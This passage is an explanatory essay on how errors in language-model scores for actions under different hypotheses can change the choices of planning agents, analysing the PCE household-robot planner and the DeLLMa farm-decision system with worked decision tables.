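# Whether language models score actions consistently across hypotheses

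## Decision tables, scores and the errors that change a choice

A planning agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, often with incomplete information. For example, a household robot sent to fetch scissors may have no record of whether they are in the kitchen or the study. It can list the possibilities, score each available action under each one, and choose the action with the highest average score, weighted by how likely each possibility is. In some recent systems, a large language model supplies these numerical scores.

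The method assumes that a score means the same thing wherever it appears. Suppose the model scores actions generously when it assumes the scissors are in the study and strictly when it assumes they are in the kitchen. Each score may look reasonable by itself, but the robot may still go to the wrong room. Some errors of this sort change what the agent does and others cancel out, and a little algebra shows which are which.

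### The decision table

Decision theory, the study of how to choose among options, normally lays out such problems in a table. Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994) gives each course of action a row and each "state of nature" a column. A state of nature is a way the unknown facts might turn out, including what other people decide. Here the rows are candidate actions and the columns are hypotheses about facts the agent cannot see, such as where an object is or what a collaborator has done. Each cell holds the value of that action if that hypothesis is true.

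| | Scissors in the kitchen (probability 0.5) | Scissors in the study (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: search the kitchen | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| *b*: search the study | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Zero stands for no progress and 1 for a perfect result. A failed search still earns something, because it rules out a room.

The usual way to choose from the table is by expected value. The agent multiplies each cell in a row by the probability of its column and adds up the results:

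$$EV(a) = \sum_h p_h \, v(a,h)$$

where $p_h$ is the probability of hypothesis $h$ and $v(a,h)$ is the value of action $a$ if $h$ is true. The hypotheses must exclude one another and together cover every case, so this robot has already ruled out the garage. Searching the kitchen comes to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, and searching the study to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. The robot goes to the kitchen, by a margin of 0.05.

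Hansson reports that the most common argument for always choosing the action with the highest expected value is that luck evens out over many decisions, so an agent that follows this rule will probably end up with more. This argument suits a robot that makes thousands of small choices a day, but it is weak for a choice that comes once and cannot be undone.

Older work on automated decisions mostly took the values in decision tables as given. Grove and Koller (1991), in *Probability Estimation in face of Irrelevant Information*, describe an agent that delivers packages by car, on foot or by post. The agent learns the probabilities of traffic and weather from its past trips, but it is given the values in its table. Horvitz and Klein (1993), in *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization*, show how such values can be calculated from ratings. Their example is a robot that collects rubbish in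 a university department, with a table of 24 cells covering four actions and six kinds of location. The engineers rate each cell for efficiency and for quietness, then combine the two ratings with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. After complaints about disrupted classes, they swap the weights and recalculate all 24 values. The ratings are still human judgments, but the same formula turns them into values in every cell, so that step cannot favour one location over another.

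A language model gives each action a conditional score, which rates the action on the assumption that a stated hypothesis is true. The model may see different text when it scores each cell of the decision table, and nothing in the procedure ensures that a 0.6 under one hypothesis represents the same merit as a 0.6 under another.

### What a fair score requires

Three properties are easy to run together here. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens: of the events to which a model gives 70%, about 70% occur. Coherence is agreement of a model's probabilities with one another. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests one form of it, the law of total probability. Take each hypothesis in turn, multiply its probability by the probability of an event $X$ if that hypothesis is true, and add up the products. The sum should equal the probability that the model gives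 to $X$ directly:

$$P(X) = \sum_h p_h\,P(X \mid h)$$

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to the scissors being in the kitchen and 0.5 to their being in the study. It also assigns probability 0.9 to the robot finding them within five minutes if they are in the kitchen, and 0.5 if they are in the study. Its direct estimate of the probability that the robot will find them within five minutes should then be 0.7. An estimate of 0.8 would be incoherent, and an observer could see this without knowing where the scissors are. Coherent estimates can still be poorly calibrated, though. If scissors in such houses are in the kitchen nine times in ten, the model's even odds are wrong even when its estimates are consistent with each other.

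The values in a decision table's cells are consistent if equal merit gets an equal score, whichever action or hypothesis the evaluator is judging. An action's wording or place in a list should not raise its score. A model could estimate probabilities very well and still score one column more generously than another.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) distinguishes between assessing a decision maker against a key of correct choices and assessing it against a stated standard of internal consistency. An agent can pass either test and fail the other. A consistency test can detect unfairness from wording. One describes the same action in two ways and compares the scores, much as Potash rewords questions to see how far the probabilities move. Generosity towards a hypothesis is harder to detect. If every action scores lower under "the scissors are in the study",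 the evaluator may be scoring too strictly under that hypothesis, or the study may be a worse place to have lost them. Telling which requires independent knowledge of the true values, or a pair of cells known to have equal merit.

### Offsets, scales and interactions

Write the model's score for action $a$ under hypothesis $h$ as

$$s(a,h) = k_h\,v(a,h) + c_h + e(a,h)$$

The offset $c_h$ is a constant that the evaluator adds to every score under $h$. The scale $k_h$, a positive number, stretches or shrinks every score under $h$. The interaction error $e(a,h)$ is whatever remains, and it belongs to one particular pair of action and hypothesis. If the evaluator scores every action under every hypothesis, the expected value that the agent computes for $a$ is

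$$\sum_h p_h k_h\,v(a,h) \;+\; \sum_h p_h c_h \;+\; \sum_h p_h\,e(a,h)$$

The middle sum does not depend on the action. It is the same for every row, so it cannot affect which row comes out on top. The computed lead of $a$ over $b$ is

$$\sum_h p_h k_h\,[v(a,h)-v(b,h)] \;+\; \sum_h p_h\,[e(a,h)-e(b,h)]$$

and the offsets have gone.

If the evaluator adds 0.3 to both scores in the study column of the scissors table, the total becomes 0.65 for searching the kitchen and 0.60 for searching the study. Both totals are 0.15 too high, but the robot still goes to the kitchen because its total is higher by 0.05.

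An offset is harmless only if it leaves the gaps between scores within a column unchanged. A ceiling on scores can change those gaps, as when the evaluator must answer between 0 and 1. Adding 0.5 to the kitchen column instead raises action *b* from 0.3 to 0.8, but raises *a* only from 0.8 to the maximum of 1. The totals become 0.60 for *a* and 0.70 for *b*, so the choice flips.

Scale errors do not cancel, because $k_h$ multiplies the differences between actions. In the formula, $k_h$ appears only as a multiplier of $p_h$, so the agent behaves as though the probability of $h$ were proportional to $p_h k_h$. Multiplying the study column by 1.5 changes its scores to 0.3 and 0.9, and action *b* then wins by 0.60 to 0.55. An agent with perfect scores would make the same choice if it believed that the scissors were in the study with probability 0.6, since the weights 0.5 and 0.75 are in the ratio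 0.4 to 0.6. With the original scores, *b* overtakes *a* once the probability of the study passes 5/9, or about 0.56. At even odds, multiplying the study column by anything above 1.25 is therefore enough to make *b* win.

Decision theorists use the same algebra when they infer people's beliefs from their choices. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that an agent's preferences do not determine a separate constant for each state, which is equivalent to the offset result. Nau adds that scale factors that differ between states "would have exactly the same effects as beliefs". An observer who sees only that the robot went to the study therefore cannot tell whether it had the wrong probability or a stretched column. To diagnose the error, the observer needs the scores themselves and something to compare them with.

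If the evaluator shrinks every column by the same factor, all the totals shrink together and the ranking of the actions stays the same. If one action is better than another under every hypothesis, no positive scaling of the columns can reverse their order. Scale errors matter when one action is better if the scissors are in one place and the other is better if they are somewhere else, which is also when a decision table is useful.

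A scorer can give equal merit equal scores under every hypothesis and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose an evaluator crowds good actions together near the top of the range, so that true values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.85. It favours no hypothesis, but the gap between the actions shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 in the kitchen column and grows from 0.4 to 0.45 in the study column, so *b* wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Because expected value depends on the sizes of the gaps, consistent scoring does not guarantee a sound choice unless equal differences in merit also get equal differences in score.

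An interaction error changes an action's total by the size of the error times the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose the evaluator overrates *b* by 0.2 in the study column and gets everything else right. The total for *b* rises to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, which beats the 0.50 of *a*. Under a hypothesis with probability 0.05, the same error would raise the total by only 0.01. A bonus for attractive wording is worse because it raises the action's score under every hypothesis. In the formula, it is an interaction error with the same value all along a row, so the full bonus is added to the total. An extra 0.06 for *b* under both hypotheses raises its total to 0.51, which also beats *a*. Random errors can change the choice too, because an agent that takes the highest total tends to take one that these errors have inflated.

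With only two actions, a scale error and an interaction error can produce the same scores. In the study column, the slip of 0.2 changes the true values of 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.8, and so does a scale of 1.5 with an offset of −0.1. Distinguishing a stretched column from a single misjudged cell requires at least three actions under one hypothesis, so tests that compare options only in pairs cannot do it.

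### When each action has a score under only one hypothesis

A full table for ten actions and ten hypotheses needs a hundred scores, so a designer may take a shortcut and score each action only under the hypothesis that makes it attractive. The household planner in *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this, counting an action's gain as zero if its assumptions fail.

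In the scissors example, the evaluator would score *a* only for the kitchen and *b* only for the study. The totals are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and *a* leads. Now bring back the offset of 0.3 in the study column, which did nothing when the table was full. Action *b* rises to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and wins. Action *a* has no score in that column, so it gets no share of the bonus. With $h_1$ for the kitchen and $h_2$ for the study, the offsets contribute

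$$p_{h_1}c_{h_1} - p_{h_2}c_{h_2}$$

to the lead of *a* over *b*, and this is zero only by coincidence. Even a constant that is the same in every column can do damage. If the kitchen had probability 0.7 and the study 0.3, an extra 0.3 on every score would hand *a* an advantage of 0.12, merely because its hypothesis is the likelier one.

The missing cells can also lead to the wrong choice when the evaluator makes no mistakes. If the value of *b* in the kitchen column is 0.6 instead of 0.3, searching the study is a decent plan wherever the scissors are, and its true expected value is 0.60, against 0.50 for *a*. But the partial scores are still 0.40 for *a* and 0.30 for *b*, so the robot takes the worse action. The partial score counts only one column for each action, so it undervalues an action that does fairly well in all of them.

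### Other rules, other weak points

Everything so far assumes that the agent has probabilities and uses them. An agent without probabilities can treat all the hypotheses as equally likely, but the result then depends on how finely it divides them. In Hansson's weather example, splitting "rain" into light and heavy rain lowers the probability of a dry day from a half to a third. Similarly, if "the study" is split into the desk and the shelves and the values stay the same, *b* beats *a* by 0.50 to 0.40. This is a real hazard when the hypotheses come from a language model, which may describe one possibility in three versions and another in one.

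Other rules don't use probabilities. The best-worst-case rule, or maximin, selects the action whose lowest value is highest. The regret rule measures how far each action falls short of the best action in each column, then selects the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Both rules are cautious, but they can select different actions. Hansson compares three ways to store nuclear waste under three possible futures. Maximin selects the first method, whose lowest value is −100, compared with −900 and −110 for the other two. The regret rule selects the third because its largest shortfall is 20, while the others have shortfalls of up to 50 and 800.

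A scoring error that shifts a whole column equally can change the choice under maximin but not under regret. In the true scissors table, the worst case is 0.2 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, so maximin favours *b*. Adding the offset of 0.3 to the study column raises the worst case for *a* to 0.5 and leaves *b* at 0.3, so maximin favours *a* instead. Under regret, the largest shortfall stays at 0.4 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, because the offset raises the best score in the column by the same amount as the others.

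| Scores | Expected value (*a*, *b*) | Worst case (*a*, *b*) | Largest regret (*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.50, 0.45: *a* | 0.2, 0.3: *b* | 0.4, 0.5: *a* |
| Study column + 0.3 | 0.65, 0.60: *a* | 0.5, 0.3: *a* | 0.4, 0.5: *a* |
| Study column × 1.5 | 0.55, 0.60: *b* | 0.3, 0.3: tie | 0.6, 0.5: *b* |
| *b* in the study + 0.2 | 0.50, 0.55: *b* | 0.2, 0.3: *b* | 0.6, 0.5: *b* |

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, explain that maximin compares payoff levels across columns, while regret uses differences within a column. In their example, every result a firm can get in a recession is worse than any result in a boom, so maximin judges the firm's plans by the recession alone. Similarly, if an evaluator scores actions under one hypothesis severely enough, a maximin planner considers only that column. Regret depends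 less on comparisons across columns, but it still weighs a shortfall in one column against a shortfall in another, so a stretched column can distort the choice, as the third line of the table shows.

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began the practice of comparing decision rules by the conditions they satisfy. The condition that matters for offsets is that adding a constant to one column should not change the choice. The lecture slides in TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010) call this "bonus invariance", and maximin violates it. The condition has weak support as a requirement of rational choice. The slides rank it below another axiom, and Puppe and Schlag say that Milnor's version has little intuitive appeal. It has a more practical use for an agent with an unreliable evaluator, because a rule that satisfies it makes the same choice, without extra work, even when the evaluator's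 errors shift every score in a column by the same amount.

The regret rule violates the axiom that the slides rank higher, which is that adding an action that does not itself win should not change the choice among the old ones. Suppose the robot could also question the person who was last in the study, an action *c* worth nothing if the scissors are in the kitchen and 0.6 if they are in the study. With all three actions in the table, the rule still selects *a*. Now suppose the evaluator mistakenly scores *c* at 0.9 in the study column. This raises the best score in that column, so the largest shortfall of *a* grows from 0.4 to 0.7, and *b* wins because its largest shortfall is still 0.5. The robot goes to a different room because of an error in the score of *c*, which it would not have chosen with or without the error. Under expected value, the same error would raise *c* from 0.30 to 0.45,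 which is still below *a*, so the choice would not change.

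## Household robots that score each branch of a tree of assumptions

Seo and colleagues' planner, PCE (Planner-Composer-Evaluator), controls pairs of simulated robots that do housework, such as putting forks in a dishwasher. Each robot sees only the room it is in and has to open a cupboard to learn what is inside. It can message its partner, but sending a message takes time it could spend moving, and the message arrives one step late. Earlier planners for these tasks relied heavily on messages. PCE instead has a language model list the robot's assumptions, attach an action to each combination of them, and score the results.

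### From reasoning to a tree

Each decision takes three calls to the language model. In the first, the planner receives the goal, the progress so far, recent messages and actions, and a list of available actions with distances, then picks an action and explains why. Seo and colleagues noticed that each action in these explanations tends to rest on one assumption of its own. Checking the bathroom cabinet makes sense if it contains something useful, but the explanation includes no comparison between this assumption and the ones that favour other actions.

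In the second call, the composer turns the explanation into a tree. Each branching point holds one assumption, with one branch for true and one for false. Each leaf holds one action. The composer's instructions limit the tree to a depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves.

The instructions include an example in which a robot in the bathroom needs forks for the dishwasher. The first assumption is that the bathroom cabinet contains a fork. If so, the robot should check the cabinet, which is 3.35 metres away. If not, perhaps its partner Bob has already taken a fork from there, and the robot should ask him. If Bob has not, the forks may be in the kitchen, 7.38 metres away. The last branching point chooses between the bedroom and the living room. (That makes four questions in a row, one more than the stated limit seems to allow.)

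Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is one hypothesis, which Seo and colleagues call a scenario. Because the questions are true-or-false, the hypotheses exclude one another and cover every case, as expected value requires. But the questions also have to be about facts, and the last one in the fork example asks whether the bedroom is the "next best room" to explore. That question compares two actions instead of describing something unknown about the house, so it is hard to say what its likelihood would mean.

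In the third call, the evaluator receives the whole tree and rates every leaf from 1 to 5 on three scales. Likelihood is how plausible the leaf's assumptions are. Gain is how far the action would advance the goal if they are true, so it is the conditional score. Cost is how much effort the action takes: 1 for a message or a move of less than 3 metres, 5 for a move of more than 15. The program then computes

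$$U(S,a) = \mathcal{L}(S)\,\mathcal{G}(a) - \lambda\,C(a)$$

where $S$ is the hypothesis, $a$ is the action on its leaf, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts (1 by default). The robot takes the action on the leaf with the highest $U$.

In one case study, the scoring works as intended. A robot has only a loaf of bread left to find and has already searched the bedroom, but the planner proposes going back there. The composer sets "the bread is in the bedroom" against "the bread is in the kitchen". The evaluator gives the bedroom a very low likelihood because the robot's log records the earlier search. This rating corrects the planner's mistake, and the robot goes to the kitchen. The gain is easy to rate here because finding the bread is worth about the same in either room.

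### Leaves ranked one at a time

Each leaf fills one cell of a decision table. The fork example has five hypotheses and five actions, so a full table would have 25 cells, but the evaluator rates only five. With the other 20 missing, an offset error under one hypothesis no longer cancels when actions are compared, because it doesn't shift every action's score equally.

The ranking can also go wrong when every rating is right, because one action may be the best choice under several hypotheses. Seo and colleagues instruct the composer to keep a separate leaf for each of these hypotheses for "expected-value computation", but their paper describes no step that adds the leaves' scores together. They also explain on their project page that the single highest-scoring leaf determines the action.

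Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and two actions cost the same. Action *X* gains 0.9 under the first hypothesis and nothing under the others. Action *Y* gains 0.8 under each of the other two and nothing under the first.

| Probability of the hypothesis | Action on its leaf | Gain | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | *X* | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.35 | *Y* | 0.8 | 0.28 |
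| 0.25 | *Y* | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The published rule picks *X*, which has the best leaf, at 0.36. But *Y* has a higher expected gain, 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.48, so a robot that follows the rule makes a quarter less progress on average than it would by choosing *Y*.

Counting gain as zero when a leaf's hypothesis is false does not work for an action that sits on two leaves, because *Y* still gains 0.8 under the third hypothesis when the second is false. A rule that gave each action its expected value would be

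$$U(a) = \sum_S \mathcal{L}(S)\,\mathcal{G}(a,S) - \lambda\,C(a)$$

with the cost outside the sum, since the robot pays for the action once. Adding up the existing leaf scores would charge *Y* twice.

The sum also needs likelihoods that add up to 1, but the evaluator's instructions do not require this. The sample answer in the instructions gives three leaves likelihoods of 4, 3 and 4. Divided by five, these add up to 2.2, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot total more than 1. Seo and colleagues describe the likelihood as an estimated probability. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), which uses a similar rule of gain minus costs to decide when a model should call a tool, does not claim that its terms are calibrated probabilities.

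Under PCE's rule, the choice can depend on how many questions the composer puts in the tree. If it had not separated the second hypothesis from the third, *Y* would have had one leaf with a score of 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48 and would have been chosen. The composer stops early when another question would make no real difference to the choice of action, which should prevent the simplest cases of this. But it cannot merge leaves on different branches, so *Y*'s score could still be split if *Y* were right both when Bob has taken the fork and when he hasn't but the kitchen is empty.

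Seo and colleagues do not report how often an action appears on more than one leaf, so it is unclear how much this harms performance in practice. The robots also replan as they go, so a bad choice may lead only to a wasted walk. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements*, provide some evidence from a different planner for the same kind of housework. Their planner compares how well each plan does on average over the same set of sampled object locations. When they replaced these samples with one definite guess about where each object was, the average time per task rose from 95 to 134 seconds. PCE weighs every leaf by its likelihood before choosing one, so its loss could be much smaller.

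### One point on a five-point scale

The ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so a one-point change can reverse the ranking of two leaves. Ignoring cost, a leaf with likelihood 4 and gain 4 scores 16, while a leaf with likelihood 3 and gain 5 scores 15. If the evaluator rates the first leaf's gain at 3 instead of 4, its score falls to 12 and the second leaf ranks higher.

Costs complicate this. The sample answer in the evaluator's instructions has these ratings:

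| Action | Likelihood | Gain | Cost | Score with ratings divided by five | Score with raw ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a fork | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.20 | 17 |
| Check a kitchen cabinet | 3 | 4 | 5 | −0.52 | 7 |
| Ask Bob about the kitchen | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 7 |

The robot grabs the fork on either scale. If the gain of grabbing it is lowered from 5 to 4, the result depends on the scale. With ratings divided by five, grabbing the fork scores only 0.04, and the robot asks Bob instead. With raw ratings, grabbing the fork scores 13, still well above the other options, because likelihood times gain can reach 25 while cost never exceeds 5.

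Seo and colleagues write that they normalise all scores to between 0 and 1, but they do not give the conversion. They also report average final scores as high as 3.63, which would be impossible on that scale. So it isn't clear how large a scoring error would change the ranking, or how much weight $\lambda = 1$ gives to cost.

Rating the whole tree in one call may help with consistency, because a model given all the leaves at once can apply the same standard to each. But this is comparative scoring, so a leaf's rating may also depend on which other leaves the composer included. Seo and colleagues did not test for either effect.

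### Results in simulated homes

Most of the experiments use C-WAH (Communicative Watch-And-Help), a simulated home in which two robots must find and place three to five objects within 250 steps. Across its 10 episodes, PCE running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini needed 42.76 steps on average. The best of four earlier systems, REVECA, needed 46.80, and the others took 60 or more. PCE also sent fewer messages, 1.70 per episode compared with 6.00 for REVECA. On TDW-MAT, a transport task with 24 episodes, the robots delivered 87.5% of the target objects with PCE and 81.25% with REVECA.

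Seo and colleagues then removed parts of the system and varied its settings on C-WAH.

| Version of PCE | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Full system | 42.76 |
| Without the evaluator | 47.34 |
| Without the composer | 46.82 |
| Planner alone | 46.69 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 58.7 |
| $\lambda$ = 1.5 | 45.4 |
| Remembering 2 messages instead of 3 | 49.5 |
| Remembering 4 messages instead of 3 | 49.7 |

Adding only the composer or only the evaluator to the planner brings no improvement. The robots save about four steps when they have both the tree and the ratings, which suggests that the ratings contain useful information. The results don't show which ratings matter, because no version removes likelihood, gain or cost separately. The saving is also smaller than the effect of remembering one message more or fewer, and it is fairly weak evidence because there are only 10 episodes and the tables give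 no measure of spread.

When Seo and colleagues halved $\lambda$, the weight on cost, the robots needed 58.7 steps, about 11 more than with no evaluator. They attribute this to a low $\lambda$ pushing the robot towards "optimistic yet risky branches".

The same result indicates what would happen if the evaluator exaggerated every gain. Multiplying all gains by a factor $k$ gives

$$k\,\mathcal{L}(S)\,\mathcal{G}(a) - \lambda\,C(a) = k\left[\mathcal{L}(S)\,\mathcal{G}(a) - \frac{\lambda}{k}\,C(a)\right]$$

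and this ranks the leaves exactly as the original gains would with $\lambda/k$ in place of $\lambda$. Halving $\lambda$ is therefore equivalent to doubling every gain. In a table without costs, a stretch that affects every column equally would do no harm. Here it would cost the robots 16 steps, because the costs do not stretch along with the gains. The experiment doesn't cover an evaluator that exaggerates gains under only some hypotheses, which could distort the choice between actions of equal cost as well.

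Much of the evaluator's benefit may come from the cost ratings. These need the least judgment, because the action list already gives the distances and the instructions define which distances count as low or high cost.

Cai and colleagues later ran PCE, also with GPT-4o mini, on a much larger set of 50 C-WAH tasks and 24 TDW-MAT tasks. Each task had an ordinary version and a version where some objects need two robots to carry them, which the robots discover only by trying. On the ordinary C-WAH tasks, with three runs of each, PCE completed every task and took an average of 90.07 seconds of simulated time, against 92.27 for REVECA. That lead of about 2%, compared with 9% in the original experiment, suggests that PCE's advantage over REVECA on C-WAH may be small. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since the first is based on seconds and the second on steps, and Cai and colleagues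 had to adapt each system to their benchmark. On the ordinary TDW-MAT tasks, PCE completed 83.3%, more than any other system, including Cai and colleagues' own, which completed 70.8%.

### Comparison with four experts

Seo and colleagues also compared the evaluator's ratings with human judgments, because good results do not show that the ratings are accurate. Using logs from 10 C-WAH tasks, they gave four people who knew the benchmark the same information and trees as the evaluator. These experts rated likelihood, gain and cost from 1 to 5. The evaluator's ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.91 points for likelihood, 1.10 for gain and 0.88 for cost (mean absolute error). Seo and colleagues call this "strong alignment" and say the error was larger for gain because judging future usefulness is subjective.

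An evaluator that ignored the tree and always answered 3 would provide a useful comparison. If the experts used all five ratings equally often, its average error would be

$$\frac{2+1+0+1+2}{5} = 1.2$$

which is only 0.1 worse than the real evaluator's error for gain. If the experts preferred the middle of the scale, it could even do better. For example, if they gave 40% threes, 20% each of twos and fours, and 10% each of ones and fives, always answering 3 would produce an error of 0.8, lower than all three of the reported errors. Seo and colleagues don't give the distribution of the experts' ratings, so their figures cannot rule this out.

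The paper also doesn't report how closely the experts agreed. If two experts typically differed by a full point, an evaluator with an error of 1.10 would be nearly as good as another expert, and "strong alignment" would be a fair description.

In related work, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' stated confidence matched their success on tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the current step number.

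An average error also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across leaves, which affects whether the robot chooses differently. Suppose the evaluator rates every gain one point too high. Its average error is 1.0, slightly better than the reported figure. But a leaf with likelihood 2 and gain 3, which should beat a leaf with likelihood 5 and gain 1 by 6 to 5, now loses by 8 to 10, because the extra point adds more to the likelier leaf's score. An evaluator that is one point too high on some leaves and one point too low on others has the same average error but may reverse different choices.

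*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, also warns that accurate predictions of outcomes can miss the small differences that decide which action ranks first. A more direct check on PCE would compute $U$ from the experts' ratings and count how often those ratings lead to the same action as the evaluator's. Seo and colleagues probably had the data for this, since the experts rated the same trees.

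They offer two further arguments for the evaluator's reliability. One is that PCE works better with stronger models. It needed 42.76 steps with GPT-4o mini and 59.20 with Gemma3:4B, a small model from Google. They take this as confirmation that the evaluator's scores become more precise with a stronger model. But the planner and the composer run on the same model as the evaluator, so the improvement could come from any of the three.

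Seo and colleagues also argue that the evaluator acts as a "structural safety layer" that keeps the composer's errors from affecting the robot's actions. A panel of three experts judged 80.6% of the composer's assumptions valid. Leaves whose assumptions were all valid had an average likelihood rating of 3.28, compared with 2.85 for leaves with at least one invalid assumption. The gap in average final score was larger, at 3.63 compared with 2.51.

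The evaluator does seem to rate such leaves lower, but that conclusion goes too far. A likelihood of 2.85 is still near the middle of the scale, and the averages do not show how often a leaf with an invalid assumption ranked first. Part of the drop may also come from the leaves' depth in the tree. A deeper leaf depends on more assumptions, so it is less likely to be true and more likely to include an invalid one. An evaluator that merely gave longer paths lower ratings would produce some of the same difference. Also, "invalid" did not always mean false. When the composer attributed an assumption to the planner's reasoning, the experts counted it as valid only if the reasoning explicitly supported it, whether or not it was true of the house.

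### Rescoring the same action

None of these checks tests whether a gain of 4 means the same thing under different hypotheses. Testing that would require asking the evaluator to rate the same action under every hypothesis in the tree, and repeating the request to see how much the ratings vary by chance. Seo and colleagues did neither, and no later study appears to have done either for PCE. Cai and colleagues compare completed tasks, times and the amount of text the models process, but not the evaluator's ratings.

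Repeated scoring is a routine check elsewhere. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade solutions to a spaceflight problem. The researchers had it grade 20 of them five times each and calculated the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between solutions. It was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the average of five. For PCE, five ratings per leaf would mean five evaluator calls per decision, and averaging them would also give finer scores than whole numbers. Averaging would not remove a bias present in every rating, such as scoring one hypothesis too generously.

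*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) comes closest to a test across hypotheses, and it examines choices. A model selects one of six actions, and the researchers change the fact that determines the right action. They check whether the choice changes accordingly and whether it stays the same when they add irrelevant cues. A model could pass this test and still have an offset error, which would distort PCE's ranking.

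*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies a similar design to a model's verdicts. The researchers kept a medical conversation and a grading criterion fixed, and swapped a response written to satisfy the criterion for one written to violate it. The verdict should have reversed every time, but the expected reversal occurred in only 37.7% of pairs. A version for PCE would keep the action fixed and reverse the assumption, for instance from "the cabinet contains a fork" to "the cabinet contains no fork". If the gain rating for checking the cabinet barely changed, the evaluator would be rating how sensible the action sounds in general. Grading medical answers is a different task, so the 37.7% figure doesn't predict how PCE would perform.

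Economists can test for the same fault without scores. They offer a person bets on different states of the world at various prices, then check whether one set of probabilities and one scale of value could explain all the choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how to adapt such tests to language models and reports that nobody appears to have done so. The standard theory behind the tests, subjective expected utility, assumes that the scale of value stays the same in every state. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's answers fit a single dollar scale and reports that they do not. But the items it uses are flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms, and the model does not have to value them under competing hypotheses.

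PCE would be a convenient system to test because its robots run in a simulator. A researcher could put the fork in the location given by a hypothesis, run each action, and measure how much closer the robots get to the goal. These measurements would supply the true values that are usually missing. The researcher could also easily build pairs of cells with equal merit, such as opening a cabinet when the last fork is in it and opening a drawer at the same distance when the fork is in the drawer. The full set of gain ratings for the tree in the composer's instructions would be 25 instead of five.

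## Farm and stock decisions made by ranking states and actions together

An older system, DeLLMa (Decision-making Large Language Model assistant), fills in far more of the decision table than PCE does. Liu, Fu and colleagues (*DeLLMa*, 2025) designed it for expensive one-off choices, such as which fruit a farmer in California should plant next year. DeLLMa scores every action under the same set of hypotheses, whereas Seo and colleagues score each action only on its own branch. The language model only ranks cells of the table from best to worst, and a statistical procedure turns the rankings into scores.

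### From a crop report to a sample of hypotheses

The language model receives the farmer's goal, the list of fruits, a summary of a US Department of Agriculture report, and recent prices and yields. It first lists unknown factors that could affect the result. A choice between apples and avocados has six factors: the climate, supply-chain disruptions, and changes in each fruit's price and yield. Each factor has three possible values, such as "increase", "no change" and "decrease" for a price. A hypothesis, which Liu and colleagues call a state, takes one value for every factor, so six factors produce 3⁶ = 729 hypotheses. All seven fruits in the study together produce 16 factors and about 43 million hypotheses.

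The model then describes the likelihood of each value with one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the phrases into numbers and rescales them so that the probabilities for each factor add up to 1. Liu and colleagues do not report the numbers. If "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "unlikely" stood for 6, 4 and 2, a climate forecast with those three phrases would become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, so "very likely" would mean only an even chance.

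The program finds the probability of a whole hypothesis by multiplying the probabilities of its values. This treats the factors as independent, which Liu and colleagues assume to keep the computation simple. But drought cuts yields, and a poor harvest often raises prices. Suppose a fruit's price is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, and its yield always moves by 20% in the opposite direction. Revenue is then 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of last year's figure either way. If price and yield were independent, the average would be 1.00. The assumption therefore overstates the expected revenue of fruits whose prices react most strongly to the harvest.

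A later method, *LAMDA*, has a language model draw an influence diagram, a chart of which uncertain factors depend on which others. People still have to review and refine the diagrams. Its developers applied the method to disease-control experts' discussions of a hypothetical pandemic.

Because 43 million hypotheses are too many to score, DeLLMa draws a random sample and pairs every action with every hypothesis in it. In the main experiments the sample contained 64 hypotheses, which makes 128 cells for two fruits. Likelier hypotheses turn up more often in the sample, so a plain average of an action's scores estimates its expected value:

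$$EV(a) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(a,h_j)$$

Using the same hypotheses for every action makes the comparison depend less on luck. If the sample contains many droughts, both fruits are scored under them. Sharing hypotheses also fills every row in each sampled column, so an offset error under one hypothesis cancels when the actions are compared, as it did in the full scissors table.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simple version that draws hypotheses separately for each action and ranks 50 cells in a single batch. It did clearly worse than the full method on the farm problems, but it also used fewer cells. When they cut the full method to eight hypotheses per action, or 16 to 48 cells in all, the two performed about equally. The larger sample therefore probably accounts for much of the full method's lead.

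### Fitting scores to rankings

The program shuffles the cells and gives them to the model in batches of 32. In one batch, the model may have to rank apples in a drought with rising apple prices against avocados in a milder year with falling avocado yields. These options differ in both hypothesis and action, so the model has to judge them by the same standard.

Each ranking then becomes a list of pairwise comparisons. In the Pairs version, every cell beats every cell ranked below it, which gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 comparisons per batch. In the Top1 version, the first cell beats the other 31, and the order of those 31 is ignored.

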